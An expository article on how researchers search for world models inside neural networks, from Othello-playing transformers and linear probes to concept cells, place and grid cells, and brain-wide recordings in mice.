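# Looking for world models inside neural networks, and why the absence of a single "world model cell" does not settle the question

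## What a world model is, and what it would mean to find one in a network

In research on artificial neural networks, a world model is an internal state of a network that corresponds to the state of the thing the network deals with, such as the position on a game board or the layout of a city's streets. Engineers do not build world models into the networks discussed here. If a network has one, it formed during training, and researchers can find it only by examining the numbers inside the network as it runs. This kind of examination is called interpretability.

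Good performance does not show that a network has a world model, because the network can succeed by cruder means. Melanie Mitchell (2025), in *LLMs and World Models, Part 1*, describes a network that classified photos of skin lesions as benign or malignant. It was more likely to output "malignant" when the photo contained a ruler, because rulers appeared more often beside malignant lesions in the training photos. A shortcut like that fails once the photos change. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025), in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?*, observe that the crucial point in many arguments about world models is whether high performance could carry over to cases unlike those in the test.

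Some researchers have looked for world models in single neurons. Rat brains contain place cells, which fire when the animal is at a particular spot. One might hope to find a similar "world model cell" in an artificial network, a neuron that represents the world model, or one of its variables, by itself.

### A network that reads Othello moves

An artificial neural network uses connected neurons, also called units, to turn one list of numbers into another. A neuron multiplies each number it receives by a weight, adds up the results together with a constant, and passes the sum through a fixed nonlinear function. One common choice, ReLU, replaces negative sums with zero. The resulting number is the neuron's activation. Neurons are arranged in layers, each of which takes its input from the layer before. The activations of a layer form a vector, which is a point in a space with as many dimensions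 as the layer has neurons. Training runs the network on many examples and adjusts the weights a little each time to reduce the error in the output, but it does not specify what the activations between input and output should represent.

In the board game Othello, two players take turns placing pieces on an 8 × 8 board. A new piece flips any line of the opponent's pieces caught between it and an older piece of the same colour, and a move is legal only if it flips something. A small network can be trained to predict the next move from only a list of the squares played so far, a design that goes back to Othello-GPT. Chawla, Hall and Lovato (2026) trained several such networks in *MetaOthello*, and described each game by a starting board, a validation rule that gives the legal moves on any board, and an update rule that gives the board after any move. After training on 20 million game sequences,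 their network scored 0.995 on ordinary Othello, on a scale where 1 means that the predicted probabilities match the true ones exactly and 0 is no better than random guessing. Legality depends on the colours of the pieces, which change as pieces flip, so predictions this good would seem to require keeping track of the board. But the score alone cannot show whether the network contains a representation of the board.

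The network is a transformer, the architecture behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Each item of the input (a token; here, one move) starts out as a vector, of 512 numbers in this case. Eight layers then work on these vectors in turn, and each layer has two parts. An attention module carries information from one position in the transcript to another, so that the vector at move 20 can receive something about moves 1 to 19. A multi-layer perceptron, or MLP, then transforms the vector at each position separately, by way of a wide row of ordinary neurons. Both parts add their results to the vector that came in. In the notation of Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of interpretability, layer ℓ computes

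h_ℓ = h_(ℓ−1) + Attn_ℓ(h_(ℓ−1)) + MLP_ℓ(h′_ℓ),

where h′_ℓ is the vector after attention has added its share. The running vector h is the residual stream. At any depth it equals the starting vector plus everything that the layers so far have added. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, described it as a communication channel: it does no processing itself, and all layers communicate through it. If the Othello network keeps a board anywhere, the residual stream is an obvious place to look.

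### Three senses of the term

In 1943, the Scottish psychologist Kenneth Craik proposed that an organism might carry a "small-scale model" of external reality in its head, as Quanta Magazine's *'World Models,' an Old Idea in AI, Mount a Comeback* recounts. The organism could then try out alternatives on the model and choose the best before acting. Craik's model both represents the present situation and simulates what could happen next, two functions that later usage has separated.

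In the weakest sense of the term, a world model only has to track the current state. Chawla and colleagues use this sense, which they describe as the usual one in interpretability. They define a world model as an internal representation from which one can reconstruct the hidden state of the process that generates the data. For the Othello network, this means that the contents of all 64 squares after move 20 can be read from its internal representation. It doesn't matter whether the network computed them by updating the board from move 19 or by working through the whole transcript again.

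A more demanding sense of the term also requires predicting change. *Latent State Design for World Models under Sufficiency Constraints* (2026) reserves "world model" for a learned system that updates its state to predict how an external world evolves, which excludes static representations. The state has to summarize more than the latest observation, develop in a way that constrains what comes next, and reflect the consequences of an agent's actions. An Othello network would meet this standard if it contained a mechanism that took a board and a candidate move and computed the resulting board, including for moves that nobody has played. Mitchell describes a scale from the computer scientist Jacob Andreas, on which the weakest model of the solar system is a table of stored answers. A map, which corresponds to state tracking, shows which planet is closest to the Sun. An orrery, which has moving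 parts, also shows where the planets will be tomorrow, and a gravitational simulator can be used to work out what would happen if the Sun were heavier.

In reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from rewards, a "world model" is something engineers build on purpose. The survey *World Models* (2026) describes it as an internal predictive model of how an environment evolves and how that evolution depends on the agent's actions. The system that David Ha and Jürgen Schmidhuber presented in 2018 set the pattern. *From Generation to Simulation* (2026) describes how one component compressed each observation into a short code, a second predicted future codes, and a small linear controller learned to act inside those predictions. The later Dreamer systems also learn in this kind of "imagination". Li and colleagues point out that the location of such a model is known because its designers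 chose it. They add that a network called a "world model" in this sense need not contain a world model in the sense they use.

Much disagreement about world models comes from confusing state tracking, causal use and simulation. Someone can deny that a language model can simulate physical events and still accept that a board position has been read out of its activations. Most researchers who search inside trained networks look for state tracking, and treat causal use and simulation as further claims that need their own evidence.

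### A definition that experiments can test

Li and colleagues turned state tracking into a precise criterion. A simplified picture of the world can be derived directly from the world or through the network, and both routes must produce the same picture.

| Symbol | Meaning | In the Othello network |
|---|---|---|
| W | the world | a game in progress, with pieces on a board |
| α | observation function, from W to X | writing down the square of each move |
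| X | the data | the transcript |
| f₁ | first part of the network, from X to Z | the layers up to, say, the sixth |
| Z | an internal space of the network | the residual stream after layer six, at every position |
| f₂ | the rest of the network, from Z to Y | the last two layers and the output step |
| Y | the output | a probability for each possible next move |
| M | the candidate world model | a list of 64 squares and what each one holds |
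| φ₁ | modelling function, from W to M | looking at the board and noting each square |
| g | read-out function, from Z to M | a calculation on the activations |

The whole network is f = f₂∘f₁, meaning f₁ first and then f₂. The internal space Z contains the world model M if

φ₁ = g∘f₁∘α,

with φ₁ and g both simple. On the left, a person looks at the board and notes what is on each square. On the right, a person writes down the moves, runs the transcript through six layers, and applies g to the activations that result. If the two lists agree, game after game, the sixth layer contains the board. Exact agreement is rare in practice, and Li and colleagues accept a good approximation. They read a partial match as evidence for a world model that explains only some of the network's behaviour, with rules of thumb doing the rest.

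The definition depends on the word "simple". Without it, one could choose any g, call its output M, and declare a world model found. Othello shows a subtler problem. The transcript determines the board completely, so a sufficiently elaborate g could replay the game from activations that merely stored the list of moves, and its success would reveal nothing about what the network had computed. The experimenter therefore has to fix a class of permitted read-outs beforehand, such as linear functions, small two-layer networks, or the values of single neurons. Simplicity is harder to define for φ₁, because most worlds have no mathematical description. There the definition falls back on functions that a person can understand, which is admittedly a vague criterion.

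The criterion for having a world model concerns how a network works internally, not how accurate it is. Li and colleagues imagine a program that predicts every tic-tac-toe board by looking up the sequence of moves in a table. The program never makes a mistake, but they see no use in saying that it has a model of the game.

Some cases satisfy the equation and are still uninteresting, so the authors add further conditions.

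A world model is *learned* if the same kind of simple read-out, applied to the raw input, would fail to produce it. In Othello, pieces never leave the board, so apart from the four squares filled at the start, a square is occupied exactly when its name appears in the transcript. A weighted sum over the raw input can therefore recover which squares are occupied. The same does not hold for a piece's colour, which depends on which later moves flipped it. In language, counts of which words occur near each other already contain a rough linear map of geography, so finding one inside a language model does not show that the model's layers produced it. One safeguard is to replace the trained layers with a random function and check whether the read-out still works.

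A world model is *emergent* if no simple function of the network's output produces it either. The term does not refer here to abilities that appear suddenly during training. Finding sentiment inside a network trained to label sentiment is unsurprising, because the network outputs sentiment labels. The Othello network outputs only probabilities for moves, so a board found inside it would not be a copy of its output.

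A world model is *causal* if the network's output depends on it. A network might represent the board perfectly in one part of Z while f₂ uses only another part, in which case the represented board would not affect the output. Let A be an aspect of the output that varies from input to input, and let h be the function that extracts it from Y. The world model is causal with respect to A if there is a function φ₂ from M to A such that h∘f₂ = φ₂∘g. A natural test is to alter the activations until g gives a different colour for one square, then check whether the predicted moves become the ones that are legal on the altered board. Li and colleagues give the example of a "sentiment neuron" in a network trained on Amazon reviews. The neuron's value affects the tone of the text but does not determine the next character. They call a world model *causally complete* if M determines the output entirely,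 which they expect only in small artificial tasks such as modular addition.

Finally, a *local* world model covers only part of the world. Belinda Li, Maxwell Nye and Jacob Andreas found in 2021 that a language model tuned on descriptions of actions in one narrow domain internally represented the resulting situation. There is no evidence that the representation played any role in handling text on other subjects. Li and colleagues suspect that such limited models are the most one can hope to find in general-purpose systems.

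### One neuron or a weighted sum

The read-outs a search permits determine what it can find. A search for a world model cell limits g to a single coordinate of Z. A linear probe, the most common tool in the field, lets g be any weighted sum of the coordinates. Picking out one neuron is the special case where that neuron has a weight of one and the others have zero, so a linear probe can in principle find any world model cell that exists. It can also find a world model when no single neuron is enough to read it out.

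A network can represent the colour of the piece on each square without having a separate neuron for each square. Suppose that squares C3 and F6 both hold a piece, and write c and f for their colours, with +1 for white and −1 for black. In one network, neuron A has the activation c and neuron B has the activation f, so each is a cell for its square. In another, A has the activation c + f and B has c − f. A is then 2 when both pieces are white, −2 when both are black, and 0 when they differ. If all four combinations are equally common, A alone determines the colour of C3 half the time, and guessing the rest gives an average accuracy of 75%. B alone does no better. But (A + B)/2 always equals c, and (A − B)/2 always equals f. The second network therefore holds the same information as the first, in a form that a linear read-out of both neurons recovers perfectly but an inspection of single neurons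 does not.

How likely the mixed arrangement is depends on the part of the network. In the hidden row of an MLP, the nonlinear function acts on each neuron separately, which gives individual neurons a special status that Barez and colleagues call a privileged basis. A single neuron there can meaningfully stand for one variable. Nothing in the design of the residual stream singles out its coordinates in this way. One could rotate the whole stream, adjust the surrounding weights to match, and get the same behaviour from the network. In theory, then, the stream's 512 coordinates have no particular meaning, so they are not a natural place to look for cells. However, Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023) report in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream* that the coordinates of real transformers are not fully arbitrary. They tentatively attribute this to Adam, a widely used training algorithm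 that scales its adjustments coordinate by coordinate. Cells in the stream are therefore somewhat less improbable than the theory implies, but still not the expected case.

### Codes, cells and modules

Neuroscientists and computer scientists named these arrangements decades ago. Hinton, McClelland and Rumelhart (1986), in *Distributed Representations*, call a representation local when each entity has its own computing element. In a distributed representation, each entity is a pattern over many elements, and each element takes part in representing many entities. Foldiak and Endres (2008), in *Sparse coding*, define the local case a little more loosely, allowing an item to have a small set of neurons as long as no neuron serves more than one item. They compare it to a keyboard on which each key stands for one character. In a dense code, at the other extreme, the state of every neuron matters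 for every item. Sparse codes lie between the two, with a small fraction of the neurons strongly active for any one item and a different subset for each.

If neurons are either on or off, N of them can represent at most N items in a local code, but up to 2^N in a dense code. Counting every arrangement of 64 squares with three possible contents, legal or not, there are 3^64 Othello boards, or about 3.4 × 10^30. No network could set aside a neuron for each. A dense code could distinguish them all with 102 neurons, though reading it might take a complicated calculation. Another option is to give a neuron to each possible content of each square, which takes 64 × 3 = 192 neurons, a modest number for a network of this size. This code is local for squares but distributed for boards. Foldiak and Endres similarly remark that a scene can have a distributed code while the objects in it have local or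 sparse ones. A network using this code could therefore have a cell for the state of C3, but not one for the entire board.

There are still reasons to expect distributed codes. In an example from Hinton and colleagues, a network learns that chimpanzees like onions by changing the connections of the neurons in its chimpanzee pattern. If the gorilla pattern shares many of those neurons, the network's output for gorillas changes too. With one neuron per animal, the new fact would affect only the chimpanzee unless some extra mechanism spread it. Local codes have advantages too, such as being easy to read and causing little interference between items. Sparse codes keep some of the advantages of each.

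A cell is also different from a module, although failed searches for either can look alike. A module is a part of a brain or network that does one job and could be removed without much effect on the other parts. It may contain many neurons, none of which means anything alone. Hinton and colleagues expected distributed patterns inside specialized modules, and described their scheme as "local at a global scale but global at a local scale".

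Large language models seem to have groups of neurons that specialize by domain. Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, took 46 tasks in language, formal reasoning, social reasoning and physical reasoning, and identified the 0.1% of MLP neurons that contributed most to each. Across six models, two tasks from the same domain shared 12.9% of these neurons on average, and two tasks from different domains shared 3.0%. Disrupting the top neurons for one task lowered accuracy by 25.9% on other tasks in its domain, and by 2.5% on tasks in other domains. The groups are fairly loose, since most of the top neurons differ even between tasks in the same domain. Finding a set of neurons for physical reasoning would also not be enough to establish a world model, because it would show where some of the computation happens but not whether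 any internal state corresponds to the scene in question.

Inspecting neurons one by one can also miss modules. The standard test for modules is double dissociation, in which damage to one part impairs task A but spares task B, and damage to another part does the reverse. *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest* (Saha, Bergen and Khosla, 2026) applies this test to small networks trained on 11 cognitive tasks, focusing on two that share no computation. In one type of network, removing sets of neurons gave a dissociation score of 0.00. Removing directions in activation space, which are fixed weighted combinations of neurons, raised the score to 0.37 when the directions had to be at right angles and 0.47 without that restriction. In a second type of network, removing sets of neurons already gave a score of 0.59, so modules correspond to sets of neurons in some networks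 but not in others. Saha and colleagues stress that a distributed code is compatible with separable functions but does not guarantee them.

The definition of a world model doesn't specify how the network stores it. It might be in single neurons or in patterns across thousands, and in a separate module or mixed in with everything else the network does. To tell whether a given network has one, we need to test whether some simple read-out of the activations recovers the state of the world when the same kind of read-out from the input or the output would not, and whether the network's behaviour depends on the information recovered.

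## Recordings from brains: single cells, populations and brain-wide maps

The idea that one neuron could represent something as complicated as a person comes from neuroscience. Neuroscience also provides the best-supported example of a world model in any network of neurons, the map of space in and around the hippocampus. Neuroscientists first recorded one cell at a time. They can now record from hundreds at once and cover most of a mouse's brain, and these wider recordings have changed what single cells appear to do.

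### Grandmother cells and concept cells

A "grandmother cell" is a hypothetical neuron that responds to one specific, complex thing. *The Value of Failure in Science* (Barwich, 2019) traces the term to a 1969 lecture at MIT, in which the neuroscientist Jerome Lettvin told students about a fictional Russian neurosurgeon. The surgeon treats Portnoy, the hero of a Philip Roth novel, by removing the brain cells that encode his memory of his mother. Portnoy still understands what a mother is, but has lost all associations with his own. Encouraged, the surgeon moves on to grandmother cells. Lettvin was mocking the idea that complex concepts have their own spots in the brain, but the name caught on.

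At about the same time, the Polish neurophysiologist Jerzy Konorski seriously proposed a similar idea, "gnostic units", which were cells or small groups of cells that respond to complex objects such as faces. The proposal was plausible because neurons early in the visual pathway respond to simple features such as edges, and neurons further along respond to more complex ones. If the trend continued, the pathway might end with a cell for each familiar person.

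Testing this in people requires electrodes inside the brain, which only patients with a medical need receive. Drugs fail to control seizures in about a quarter of people with epilepsy, and surgeons sometimes implant electrodes for days or weeks to find where the seizures start. *Single-cell recordings in the human medial temporal lobe* (Rey, Ison and colleagues, 2014) describes how wires 40 micrometres thick, protruding from the electrode tips, pick up individual neurons. The medial temporal lobe includes the hippocampus and the amygdala, and memory depends on it. In a screening session, the patient sees about 100 pictures of celebrities, landmarks, animals and relatives, six times each. Software then sorts the electrical pulses by shape to separate those of different neurons. Without good sorting, the most selective neurons are easy to miss. For example, one that fired for the Taj Mahal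 produced only 1% of the pulses on its wire.

Neurons in this region respond on average to only 1–3% of the pictures. The most famous one fired for seven photographs of Jennifer Aniston and for none of 80 pictures of other people and things. Many such neurons also respond to a person's written or spoken name, so they cannot be detecting a hairstyle or a pose. Researchers could tell from these neurons' firing who was in a picture, but generally not which picture of that person it was. Rodrigo Quian Quiroga, whose recordings made these neurons known, calls them concept cells.

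Quian Quiroga does not regard these neurons as grandmother cells, mainly for a statistical reason. A session samples perhaps a few dozen of the roughly one billion neurons in the medial temporal lobe, and tests 100 pictures out of the thousands of things a person knows. If every concept had just one neuron, researchers would almost never record a neuron and show its matching picture in the same session, but they find such matches often enough to build experiments on them. Rey and colleagues report an estimate, based on the numbers of neurons, pictures and responses, that fewer than a million neurons represent a given concept and that each neuron helps represent 50 to 150 concepts. On this reading, each concept has a sparse assembly of neurons, and assemblies overlap. The Aniston neuron also fired for Lisa Kudrow, her co-star in *Friends*, and another neuron fired for both Luke Skywalker and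 Yoda.

These estimates are rough, and Rey and colleagues treat them as upper bounds, because the pictures were personally relevant to the patients and because 100 pictures cannot reveal a neuron that responds to one thing in ten thousand. *When shared concept cells support associations*, a theoretical study, uses a higher figure of 0.23% of the neurons per concept, or 2.3 million in a billion. If each concept's neurons were drawn at random, two concepts would share about five neurons in every million (0.23% of 0.23%). Both the estimates and the higher figure are far above one neuron per concept.

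Barwich concludes that the grandmother cell, which was supposed to sit at the top of a fixed hierarchy that builds objects out of edges and shapes, is a failed idea. She concludes that concept cells support a different theory, in which learned associations bind neurons into sparse assemblies. She also cites an experiment with a picture that blended Bill Clinton and George Bush, in which the neurons' responses followed whom the patient reported seeing. A purely input-driven hierarchy does not explain this result well.

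Roy (2020), in a commentary on *The Value of Failure in Science*, replies that concept cells and grandmother cells are the same. Roy argues that researchers had always thought of grandmother cells as responding across the senses, and that a cell can link a face to a spoken name only by learning the association. Roy also argues that a concept cell cannot belong to a population code, sparse or otherwise, because its activity has a meaning by itself and the activity of one neuron in a population code does not.

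Roy has a point about learning, because Barwich's contrast depends on a definition of "grandmother cell" that nobody ever settled. The second argument is weaker, because it treats meaning as all or nothing. Roy (2013), in *An extension of the localist representation theory*, cites a neuron that fired for pictures of Oprah Winfrey and for her name, and less strongly for Whoopi Goldberg. The neuron's firing has a meaning because it narrows the possibilities a great deal, but other neurons are needed to identify which of the two women is present. So a neuron can be interpretable and still be one member of an assembly. The remaining question is about numbers, and the evidence on it favours Quian Quiroga.

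Concept cells account for only part of what the region represents. Reber, Bausch and colleagues (2019), in *Representation of abstract semantic knowledge in populations of human single neurons*, recorded 4,917 units in 25 patients who viewed ten pictures from each of ten categories. Classifiers trained on the units' joint activity could identify the category of pictures left out of training. Arruda and Quian Quiroga (2026), in their review *Concept Cells and the Neural Bases of Human Memory*, describe concept cells as building blocks of memory for events and contrast them with the more distributed representations that support general knowledge in the neocortex.

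Two later experiments examined what concept cells do when a person relates one thing to another. Bausch, Niediek and colleagues (2021), in *Concept neurons in the human medial temporal lobe flexibly represent abstract relations*, recorded 2,512 neurons in 12 patients. In each trial, the patient read a question such as "Bigger?", saw two pictures in succession, and chose the one that answered it. Of the 61 concept neurons, 33 also fired during a picture that did not normally activate them, if the patient had to compare it with the neuron's preferred item. One neuron responded to a picture of a tie. When a picture of a strawberry followed, the neuron fired again while the strawberry was on screen, about 400 milliseconds later than in its usual response. It did not fire again when the patient saw the same pictures but only had to count red crosses. The activity of these neurons therefore reflects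 what a person is thinking about as well as what is on the screen. The study defined "concept neuron" loosely, though, since each neuron only had to prefer one of four pictures and respond to its name.

Niediek, Reber and colleagues (2026), in *Episodic memory consolidation by reactivation of human concept neurons during sleep*, followed 1,415 units in 17 patients through the night. In the evening, each patient learned a short illustrated story built from up to 12 pictures to which their neurons had already responded. Of 314 units that responded to exactly one picture, 86 also responded to its written name, and the researchers counted these as concept cells. The cells became active together again during deep sleep, but the order in which they fired did not match the order of the story. Niediek and colleagues suggest that the cells preserve the contents of an event but not its sequence. The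 data for testing order were limited, because the 40 sessions yielded only 86 concept cells, or about two per session.

### Place cells, grid cells and the position of a rat

A concept cell indicates that a certain person or thing is being perceived or thought about, but it does not represent a layout. The evidence for an internal layout comes mostly from rats and mice, beginning with the place cells in their hippocampus. Each place cell fires when the animal is in a particular area, called the cell's place field. Rey and colleagues note that place cells resemble concept cells in several ways: they are selective, they acquire their tuning within minutes, and adjacent cells do not represent adjacent places. Place cells also keep firing in the right places after the lights go out, so they do not simply respond to what the animal sees.

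A place cell's firing means little without the rest of the population, even though the cell looks like a good candidate for a world model cell. When it is silent, the animal could be anywhere outside the cell's field. The population also forms a largely separate map for each environment, as Robinson, Descamps and colleagues (2020) explain in *Targeted Activation of Hippocampal Place Cells Drives Memory-Guided Spatial Behavior*. A cell can have its field by the door in one room and somewhere else, or no field at all, in the next. Interpreting its firing therefore requires knowing which map is in use, and that information lies in the other cells.

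With grid cells, the ambiguity is easier to calculate. These neurons lie one step away from the hippocampus, in the medial entorhinal cortex. Each fires at many places, which together form a hexagonal pattern across the floor. Neighbouring grid cells come in groups that share the spacing and orientation of the pattern and differ only in where its peaks fall. Neuroscientists call such a group a grid module, a narrower use of "module" than the general one introduced earlier. Schøyen, Beshkov and colleagues (2025), in *Hexagons all the way down*, model a grid cell as a sum of three waves. Up to a scaling factor, a cell with a peak at point p fires at position x at the rate

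g(x) = 3/2 + cos(k₁·(x − p)) + cos(k₂·(x − p)) + cos(k₃·(x − p)).

Each cosine is a set of parallel stripes. The vectors k₁, k₂ and k₃ have equal length and point in directions 60° apart. The cell fires most where the crests of all three sets cross.

Suppose the peaks are 60 cm apart, with rows running east to west. Cell A has a peak at a marked spot on the floor, cell B has one 20 cm east of the spot, and cell C has one 20 cm north of it. The formula gives these firing rates, as percentages of each cell's maximum:

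| Position of the rat, relative to the spot | Cell A | Cell B | Cell C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 cm east, 10 cm north | 59% | 59% | 59% |
| 10 cm east, 10 cm south | 59% | 59% | 8% |
| 10 cm west, 10 cm north | 59% | 5% | 59% |

Cell A alone cannot distinguish the three positions, because its rate of 59% only places the rat somewhere on a ring about 14 cm from one of the cell's peaks. Cell B's rate gives a second ring, which crosses the first at two points, the positions in the first two rows of the table. Cell C's rate distinguishes those two positions. Schøyen and colleagues prove that three cells with suitably placed peaks are enough to distinguish every position within one repeating tile of the pattern.

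But the tiles repeat, so if the rat walks 60 cm east, all three cells and every other cell in the module return to their earlier rates. Combining modules with different spacings removes much of this ambiguity. For instance, along a straight line, patterns that repeat every 60 cm and every 70 cm realign only after 420 cm. Real neurons are also noisy, so a brain would need more cells than the three in the proof. Even in the noiseless model, it takes more than three cells to make equal steps on the floor produce equal changes in activity everywhere and in every direction. When Schøyen and colleagues tried to adjust the peaks to achieve this, they failed with fewer than seven cells. With seven, the error fell from about 10 to about 10⁻¹¹.

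### A torus in the activity of grid cells

Because the pattern repeats, when a rat crosses the eastern edge of one tile into the next, the grid module's activity is the same as if the rat had re-entered the first tile at its western edge. Joining each edge of a flat tile to the opposite edge produces a torus, the surface of a ring doughnut. If the theory is right, the module's joint activity should therefore stay on a torus as the animal moves, however many cells the module has.

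In *Toroidal topology of population activity in grid cells*, Gardner, Hermansen and colleagues (2022) tested this in three rats using probes with hundreds of recording sites. They recorded 7,671 units and identified six grid modules. For the main analysis they used 65 to 149 cells per module, leaving out cells that also responded to the rat's head direction. In a module of 149 cells, the activity at each moment is a point in 149 dimensions, and a whole recording is a cloud of these points.

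Nobody can inspect a cloud like that by eye, so the researchers reduced it to six dimensions and measured its holes. The method gradually enlarges a ball around every point. As the balls grow and merge, holes appear between them and later fill in. Holes that last over a wide range of ball sizes reflect the shape of the cloud, while brief ones are mostly noise. The signature of a torus is one connected piece, two separate loops (one around the ring and one around the tube) and one enclosed cavity. All six modules had this signature while the rats foraged in an open arena, and the features lasted longer than any in 1,000 versions of the data with the cells' spike times shifted relative to one another.

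Each cell was active in a single patch of the torus, and the patches stayed in roughly the same place when the surroundings changed. The rats also ran on a raised track shaped like a wagon wheel, where the hexagonal patterns of individual cells became distorted. Between the arena and the track, the centre of a cell's patch moved by 31.5° on average, compared with 135.8° when the researchers shuffled the cells. In five of the six modules, a cell's firing in the arena depended more closely on the population's position on the torus than on the rat's position on the floor.

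Gardner and colleagues also found the torus during sleep, in five modules during REM sleep and in four during slow-wave sleep. One of the exceptions had only 72 cells, which may have been too few. In the other, the torus reappeared when they analysed only the 69 cells that fire in bursts. Since the structure persists without input from the surroundings, it probably comes from the connections among the cells. Gardner and colleagues take this as support for models in which those connections confine activity to a continuous surface, though they do not rule out other contributing mechanisms. Artificial networks can also represent variables along curved surfaces.

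Inspecting the cells one by one would reveal 149 hexagonal patterns but no torus, because the torus describes which combinations of firing rates occur across the cells. Still, this kind of recording cannot show that the rat uses the map to decide where to go.

### Making a mouse act as if it were somewhere else

Robinson and colleagues activated chosen place cells with light to test whether the map guides behaviour. Mice with their heads held still ran along a two-metre track in virtual reality. To earn sugar water, they had to stop in a reward zone for three seconds and lick at least three times. Licking more than ten times elsewhere ended the trial. A microscope recorded about 605 hippocampal neurons per session, of which about 141 were place cells. The researchers then selected either cells with fields in the reward zone or cells with fields near the start, and activated them for one second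 each time the mouse crossed a point in the middle of the track.

If place cells guide behaviour, activating the reward-zone cells should make the mouse act as though it had reached the reward. When the researchers activated these cells with light, the mice licked more at the stimulation point than they had before (p = 0.0098, 12 sessions in 8 mice), although only about 15 reward-zone cells responded on average. Licking did not increase when the researchers activated start-zone cells (p = 1) or neurons that were not place cells (p = 0.49), even though more neurons responded in that last condition. In all seven mice that received both kinds of place-cell stimulation, activating reward-zone cells raised licking more than activating start-zone cells did (p = 0.016, the lowest value the test can give for seven animals). The effect was larger in sessions where more of the targeted cells responded,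 and the number of responding cells accounted for about a third of the variation between sessions (R² = 0.34, p = 0.046).

The licking alone could mean that the reward-zone cells trigger a licking habit without representing any location. Activating the start-zone cells had a different effect, which makes this less likely. The mice spent more time beyond the reward zone (p = 0.031), as if they believed they had further to run, which fits the start-zone cells' place fields.

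This is the kind of evidence needed to show that a world model is causal, but it has limits. The samples are small, and the light probably activated some neurons outside the microscope's view. The stimulation also suppressed other place cells and left many cells with altered fields afterwards, so the behaviour may reflect a disturbance of the whole map as well as the activity of the 15 cells. The researchers chose those 15 as a group with shared tuning, so the experiment does not show that any one of them would have been enough to produce the behaviour.

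### Recording from most of the brain at once

Place cells and grid cells were found in areas that researchers chose because they expected spatial signals there. Neuroscientists who record only where they expect a signal can easily conclude that it exists nowhere else. The International Brain Laboratory, a collaboration of research groups in Europe and the United States, tried to avoid this by recording systematically across the mouse brain during a single task. In *A brain-wide map of neural activity during complex behaviour*, Meshulam, Angelaki and colleagues (2025) report recordings of 621,733 neurons in 139 mice, from 699 probe insertions in 279 brain areas. This count includes some mixtures of several cells that the software could not separate, and 75,708 of the total passed strict checks as well-isolated single neurons.

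In each trial, a striped patch appeared on the left or right of a screen, and the mouse turned a wheel to bring it to the centre. For a block of 20 to 100 trials, the patch was more likely to appear on one side, with odds of 80 to 20. Then the odds switched without warning. On some trials the patch had zero contrast, so the mouse could not see it and the only useful information was which side had been favoured lately. Mice chose correctly on 58.7% of these trials. In *Brain-wide representations of prior information in mouse decision-making*, Findling, Hubert and colleagues (2025) calculate that an observer who made the best possible estimate of the odds, and chose each side in proportion to it, would score 61.1%. The mice had evidently formed an expectation about something they could not see, a small but clear example of tracking a hidden state of the world.

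To find where the brain holds this expectation, Findling and colleagues used linear regression, in effect a linear probe, to predict the ideal observer's estimate from neural activity in the half-second or so before the patch appeared. They could decode the estimate from 73 of 242 regions, including early visual areas and motor areas as well as the frontal regions usually associated with decisions. The test for each region allowed a 5% chance of a false positive, so about 12 regions would be expected to pass by chance. A stricter analysis added imaging data from the surface of the cortex and corrected for the number of regions tested, and 58 regions remained.

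Slow signals can make this kind of decoding misleading. The favoured side stays the same for dozens of trials, and recordings also drift slowly as a probe shifts in the tissue. Two slow trends can easily line up by chance, and a regression will then appear to decode the expectation from neurons unrelated to it. Ordinary significance tests don't detect this error because they assume that trials are independent.

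To deal with this, the researchers generated 1,000 artificial sequences of stimuli, called pseudosessions, for every real session. They used the same random rules and calculated what an ideal observer would have expected in each pseudosession. They tried to decode these expectations from the real neural activity. The mouse had never seen the artificial sequences, so any success had to come from slow trends that happened to coincide. A real result counted as significant only if it scored higher than 95% of the pseudosessions. In one recording of 160 neurons in the orbitofrontal cortex, the regression explained 35% of the variation in the ideal observer's estimate, or 28% after subtracting the typical pseudosession score. This control accounts for drift, but it doesn't rule out every other variable that might change with the expectation.

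Posture is one example, because a mouse that expects the patch on the left may lean left, and neurons that register the lean would then reflect the expectation only indirectly. Findling and colleagues could decode the expectation from video of the mice's bodies alone in 65 of 171 sessions. They therefore subtracted the part of the expectation that posture and movement could predict and tried to decode the remainder from the neurons. Across regions, decoding accuracy for the remainder was closely correlated with accuracy for the full expectation (0.89). A similar check on eye position supported the results from early visual areas. Posture is therefore unlikely to explain the whole effect, though these checks can only remove movements that the cameras captured.

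The decoder can also succeed with the wrong variable. The mice's behaviour fitted a cruder rule than the ideal observer's. They seem to have averaged their own recent choices, with a memory of five or six trials. Neural activity also matched this rule better than the ideal observer's. The ideal estimate could be decoded largely because it resembles the average the mice were tracking. Successful decoding shows that activity carries information related to a variable, but further comparisons are needed to find out which variable the brain represents.

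Decoding also does not show whether a region uses the information. On zero-contrast trials, the decoded expectation predicted which way the mouse would turn the wheel, which suggests that the region might use it. But a region could receive the expectation from elsewhere without influencing the choice. Meshulam and colleagues point to earlier studies in which silencing regions that seemed to be involved in a decision had little effect on behaviour. Some of the regions where decoding failed may well carry the expectation too. Findling and colleagues estimate that a region needs about ten recordings to reach the significance levels they report, and the median region had six.

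### What damage and brain scans say in favour of specialised regions

The brain-wide recordings also contain evidence of specialisation, so regions that share a signal are not interchangeable, even when the signal appears in a quarter of the brain's regions. Meshulam and colleagues found signals about reward and movement almost everywhere, but signals about the visual stimulus in a narrower set of regions, beginning with the classical visual areas. Gardner and colleagues aimed their probes at one small part of the brain, and grid cells made up between 8% and 26% of the cells they recorded.

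Damage provides stronger evidence because it can reveal what a region is needed for. In a 1982 experiment, Richard Morris and colleagues trained rats to swim to a platform hidden just below the surface of cloudy water. Rats with damage to the hippocampus had great difficulty learning where the platform was, but could swim to one they could see. This showed that they could still swim and were motivated to escape, but had lost the ability to find a place from memory. Rey and colleagues note that in people, damage to the medial temporal lobe impairs detailed recall of past experiences and the ability to imagine new situations. These findings are compatible with a distributed code, because the hippocampus can be indispensable for navigation even if every location in its map depends on many cells.

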